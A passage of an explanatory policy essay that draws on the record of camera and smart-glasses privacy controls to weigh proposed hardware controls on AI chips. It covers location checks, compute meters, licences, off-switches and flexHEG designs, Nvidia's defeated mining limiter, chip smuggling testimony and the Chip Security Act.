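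Friction also has to restrain the manufacturer, which is difficult because the manufacturer usually creates the friction. Meta writes the software that checks the light and also wrote NameTag. Amazon withdrew the Echo setting that kept recordings on the speaker. Outside pressure seems to have mattered more in these cases than anything in the hardware. NameTag was removed a day after WIRED's report, whereas Meta spent months repairing the check on its light.

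Some authorities have decided not to rely on the device. New York banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts, according to *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026). Court officers can enforce the ban without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the glasses' light, as long as they recognise the glasses. Soares reports that the Dutch data protection authority urges venue owners to adopt house rules against smart glasses, and that Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court in November to halt sales of Meta's glasses. The groups also want the court to bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. A ruling is due by 24 December.

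Law can also become more permissive. According to Soares, EU member states support changes to data protection law that would recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a basis for AI training. Their text also drops the unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. People could still object, but in some circumstances a company could continue anyway.

Whichever rules apply, a person has to know she was recorded before she can invoke them. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, HateAid's managing director, described this to Soares as "the first hurdle". If the wearer has disabled the recording light on the glasses, or the woman mistook them for ordinary ones, she may never find out.

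## What this record implies for controls on AI chips

Anyone who dislikes a camera's restrictions can buy a different camera, but a company that wants to train a leading AI model has much less choice, because a few manufacturers make nearly all the chips that are fast enough. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want chipmakers to add hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features that report, verify or limit how people use a chip.

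Controls on AI chips would do little for the woman in the doorway, since face recognition software runs on an ordinary laptop. Their supporters mostly want to enforce export rules or let rival states check each other's most powerful AI systems. But the chips would depend on secret keys, attestation and software that the owner cannot change, much as the cameras do. The cameras' record is therefore some evidence of how well chip controls would work.

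### How the mechanisms work

A location check tests whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time taken sets a maximum distance. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a software version of the check would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

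A meter on the chip could count the arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 a second. At that speed, 1,160 H100s would reach the threshold in about 100 days, and their combined records could show whether a developer had crossed it. H100s already count operations, but Nvidia added the counters for debugging. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined owner, because the chip's firmware gives access to them.

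A chip with an expiring licence slows down or stops unless its owner regularly obtains a new signed permission. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed, so a 10-day job would take nearly three years.

The researcher James Petrie has proposed spreading about 10,000 off-switches across each chip. Each would check licences and control a small piece of the chip's logic, so an attacker could not remove the control at a single point. A switch needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and all 10,000 would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough to include defences against physical attack.

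*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general control called a flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", and all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor. This processor could sign statements about the chip's work and combine them with statements from other chips, so a developer could prove that a model took fewer than a set number of operations without revealing the exact number. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, a separate detector would erase the keys, and it could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

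The flexHEG comes closest of these designs to controlling what developers do with captured data. According to Ansari, it could use hashes to verify which data a developer trained on, so a photographer might be able to check whether a particular file was used. But this would miss resized copies, because their hashes differ from the original's.

On their own, location checks and meters only report information, so a chip that fails a check still works. Licences and off-switches withhold computing power. A flexHEG can report or withhold, depending on its firmware. A location check can also withhold computing power if the chip stops working whenever it cannot prove where it is.

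### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's April 2026 review covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each one on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative, and assesses how well it would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a treaty with many members, and voluntary action by companies.

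Domestic regulators could mostly rely on existing tools, such as cloud companies' billing records and their power to refuse service, but treaty members would have to check claims by rivals who might be lying. Ansari's central finding is that the mechanisms most needed for those checks are also the least mature.

| Mechanism | Reports or withholds | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Reports | Deployable now |
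| Location checks in software | Reports | Near-term |
| Operation meters on the chip | Reports | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | Either | Needs research |
| Off-switches on the chip | Withholds | Needs research |
| Training runs that several parties must approve | Withholds | Speculative |

The mismatch has exceptions. Ansari also rates physical inspection, power monitoring and chip registries highly for a treaty, and initial inspections could begin without new technology. Power readings can already reveal a large data centre, but they alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation.

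States also have limited time to impose on-chip controls, because they can do so only while a few companies make the most advanced chips. Ansari expects that period to end between about 2032 and 2036. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If the firms started now, enough chips would have the controls between 2032 and 2034. These ratings and dates are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have disclosed.

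### What chips have in common with cameras

A pessimist could argue that chip controls will fail as many camera controls have. Chips at least partly share five weaknesses with cameras: the owner has the hardware, the device's reports depend on secret keys, one flaw can affect every unit, old units stay in use for years, and the vendor can change the rules.

Like a shop owner with a camera, a data-centre operator has unlimited physical access to its own chips. Ansari quotes a warning from the research organisation RAND that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The problem is smaller for rented chips, because someone who rents computing power from a cloud company never touches the hardware, and the company can close the account.

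The TEE.fail researchers have already run unprotected workloads that passed Nvidia's attestation checks, so pessimism about keys doesn't depend on an analogy with cameras. A location check would also fail if someone extracted a chip's signing key. The check uses response time to judge how far away the key is, so a computer in Singapore that held the key could answer for a chip in Shanghai. Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that would erase the keys before anyone could reach them. According to Ansari, nobody has yet built the design or tested it against physical attack.

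Class breaks are a danger for chips too. One flaw halted Nikon's signing service, and one flaw in the firmware that checks licences could lift the restrictions on every chip running it. Physical attacks are harder to scale. Ansari argues that a state's laboratory could open and alter a few chips but not thousands. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture would be more serious because every chip in the production run would contain it.

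Slow replacement is a milder problem for chips than for cameras. A doorway camera may stay in place for ten years, but AI companies have a strong reason to buy newer chips, which do more work for the same electricity. However, the old chips still run, and others can buy them.

The vendor's power to change the rules may matter more for chips than for cameras. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG could be built to stop running unless its owner installed a firmware update every three months or so. This would spread security fixes quickly, but whoever signed the updates could also change what every chip is allowed to do. When Amazon changed its Echo speakers, some customers lost a privacy setting. An unwelcome firmware update to AI chips could stop a country's data centres.

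Petrie and colleagues write that different groups could hold this power, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Requiring several governments to sign would involve the same trade-off between safety and quick repairs that a sealed camera's list of approved programs does.

### What makes chips different

Computing power can't be copied. A single leaked film was enough to supply everybody, and a single missed picture can identify the person in it, but an unlocked chip gives its owner only one chip's worth of work. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and a control works on 95 per cent of them. The remaining 5,000 would take at least 1,800 days to finish a training run that the full set could complete in 90. A 5 per cent failure rate could therefore be good enough for a limit on training, even though it would do little to protect people from being identified in pictures.

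This reasoning assumes that the control fails one chip at a time. If someone finds a firmware flaw that unlocks all 100,000, the difficulty of copying chips no longer helps, because other people can copy the unlocking method.

The trained model can be copied too, and anyone who obtains its file can run it, usually with far fewer chips than the training took. Ansari also describes how a developer could train a large model above a legal threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A chip control therefore has to work before the first training run ends.

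The need for many chips is less of a safeguard than it might seem. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 operations. Reaching that in 100 days would take about 35,000 H100s running at a third of their top speed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Those chips presumably went to many buyers, but the total is large enough that scarcity alone would not enforce a limit.

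The small number of manufacturers matters more. The argument against copy protection depended on people being able to choose a device without the control. Ansari notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the most advanced chip manufacturing and that Samsung and Intel are its only rivals. If governments made those companies build a control into every new design, a buyer who wanted to avoid it would have to use older or slower chips. This advantage shrinks as Chinese chipmakers improve.

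Inspection probably makes the biggest difference. Nobody can visit millions of smart glasses to see whether the recording light still works. But a data centre with 35,000 chips uses tens of megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips and examine their seals. The hardware would then only have to preserve evidence of tampering until the next visit, rather than resist tampering by its owner forever. Ansari recommends this standard and compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites.

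Inspectors need the owner's consent or legal power over the site. States that sign a treaty might let them in, but a smuggler would not. An inspector can also find that a chip is missing from its approved destination without learning where it went.

Developers may also come to depend less on large sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on computers spread across continents. In one case, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether such methods can produce models that keep up with the leading ones.

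### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to stop owners of its chips from using them for one purpose. In February 2021 it announced that the RTX 3060, a new graphics card for games, would run at about half speed when it detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying cards that gamers wanted. Nvidia said that a secure link between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software a computer uses to control the card) would stop people from removing the limit.

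In March, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that lifted the limit on some computers. It put a revised limiter on more of its cards in May. By August, mining software could recover about 70 per cent of the full speed, and in May 2022 a mining company announced software that restored full speed on most of the cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which ended most of the demand.

Nvidia's mining limiter lasted about 15 months against owners with money at stake. Miners didn't need a laboratory to defeat it, because Nvidia made one mistake and they could download everything else they needed. This was a class break on a chip, and it is better evidence than any camera case of what happens when a vendor relies on firmware and a driver to restrict paying customers.

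However, the limiter had to recognise one kind of calculation among many, so the miners' programmers could look for ways to avoid detection. A licence that slows all calculations does not have that problem. The miners were also breaking no export rule and expected no inspectors. The case therefore counts most against mechanisms that must distinguish forbidden from permitted work. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

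### Smuggled chips and Nvidia's location software

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" that people were smuggling its chips into China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). He has since changed his account. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang admitted under oath on 1 December 2026 that some chips had been diverted there (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

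Huang said this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, who built them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. He said it was hard to know who was using the chips because those later buyers were not Nvidia's customers. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

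Huang also told the senators that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps verify the identity and location of chips beyond its immediate customers. He conceded that some customers or countries might not accept it. Nvidia first described software of this kind in December 2025, as an option that data-centre operators could install.

If location-reporting software is optional, investigators can learn little from a chip that does not report its location, just as they can learn little from an unsigned photo when most cameras do not sign. Suppose smugglers hold 10,000 of a million chips abroad, and none of the 10,000 reports its location. If a fifth of the other chips run the software, only about one in 80 of the chips that do not report is smuggled. If 99 per cent run it, about half are, and investigators could follow up a list like that.

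Even an accurate location does not show who is using the chip. Mollman and Feldman report lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies could obtain computing power remotely, and Senator Andy Kim pressed Huang about companies that rent it out. A chip in a Singapore data centre would pass its location check while a customer in China used it over the internet. A regulator would need the cloud company's customer records to detect this.

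The investigation has centred on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Gioino reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Huang says that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. Republicans on the House committee said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Location records might have helped settle whether the chips had moved, but a sales ledger and a visit to the data centre would also have answered much of that question.

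### Why locks are weaker than reports

The camera evidence counts more strongly against controls that withhold computing power than against controls that report its use. An owner who defeats a lock benefits at once and knows the attempt worked, because the chip runs at full speed. People who sold modified smart glasses could similarly show customers that the modification worked. But someone who forges a location report cannot tell whether an inspector will later compare it with the chips in the building.

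The forged attestation reports of 2025 and 2026 weaken the case for reporting, because they show that a signed report is not sufficient proof when a hostile owner has the hardware. But a regulator can check a report against customs records, electricity bills and inspection results, whereas no outsider is there to notice if a licence check fails on a smuggled chip.

A lock would still make 35,000 smuggled chips much less valuable if a laboratory needed weeks to remove it from each one. No chip has such a lock yet. It would have to be built into the chip's circuits, as in Petrie's off-switches, because a single flaw could defeat a firmware lock on every chip.

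### Objections to an off-switch

A lock can also do harm when it works. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hidden access and remote off-switches would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read messages, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed commercially. Reber did not object to optional software that the customer controls, and Fleet Intelligence is closer to that than to an off-switch.

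Reber's point is sound, although Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because customers abroad may avoid a chip that the US government could turn off. A class break in a camera lets owners ignore a restriction, whereas a stolen licensing key might let an attacker shut down other people's chips. Splitting the key among several independent authorities would reduce this risk, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail.

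China, as a buyer, has raised the same danger. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. A year later, Beijing called the plan to add new chip controls to the US defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

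Beijing would probably oppose US export controls in any form, but its security complaint is a practical problem for supporters of off-switches. A state that fears a foreign off-switch has another reason to build its own chips. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chip development. An off-switch under American control could therefore weaken the concentration of manufacturing that made it possible to impose. Ansari thinks better engineering alone cannot solve the sovereignty problem. Petrie and colleagues hope to reduce it by publishing the whole design and letting many states share control.

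Controls on AI chips raise civil-liberties objections on behalf of the people and companies that use them. Meters and activity logs can reveal what customers are working on, and a corrupt government could misuse a registry of chips. Ansari also reports warnings that central control of computing power could favour the largest AI companies over academics and open-source developers. Countries with few chips would have little say in the rules.

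These objections apply much less to a mechanism that covers only the largest training runs. Petrie and colleagues would let a chip owner prove compliance without showing the underlying work, and they discuss permanently exempting some workloads from later rules. That exemption would also need protection from the firmware updates, or whoever signed the updates could remove it.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

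Congress has mostly chosen reporting requirements. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, originally planned a two-part bill. According to Reuters, one part would require regulators to track chips after sale, and the other would stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, focuses on tracking. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft did not mandate off-switches and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

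The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three weeks later, Huang told the Senate that Fleet Intelligence was already in use, so it is hard to argue that software location checks are infeasible. This does not show whether the checks would still work if an owner tampered with the chip.

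As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Lawmakers plan to attach it and two other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) describes this as his first signal of support. Congress could publish the full text within days.

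The second measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell. The US government currently allows sales of the H200, which is one generation older, case by case. The third measure, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. Both are conventional export controls that would not require any special feature on a chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be a location signal, but the department could also accept "periodic on-site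 audits or inventories" at the approved destination.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that owners who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating items first. This is a good objection, because extracted keys and firmware flaws threaten audits less than any other part of the system, and a predictable schedule would waste that advantage. Rehman also thinks a year is too long and wants the department to act well before the deadline. Chips already smuggled to China would probably never carry the mechanism, since the requirement applies when a company exports or transfers a chip.
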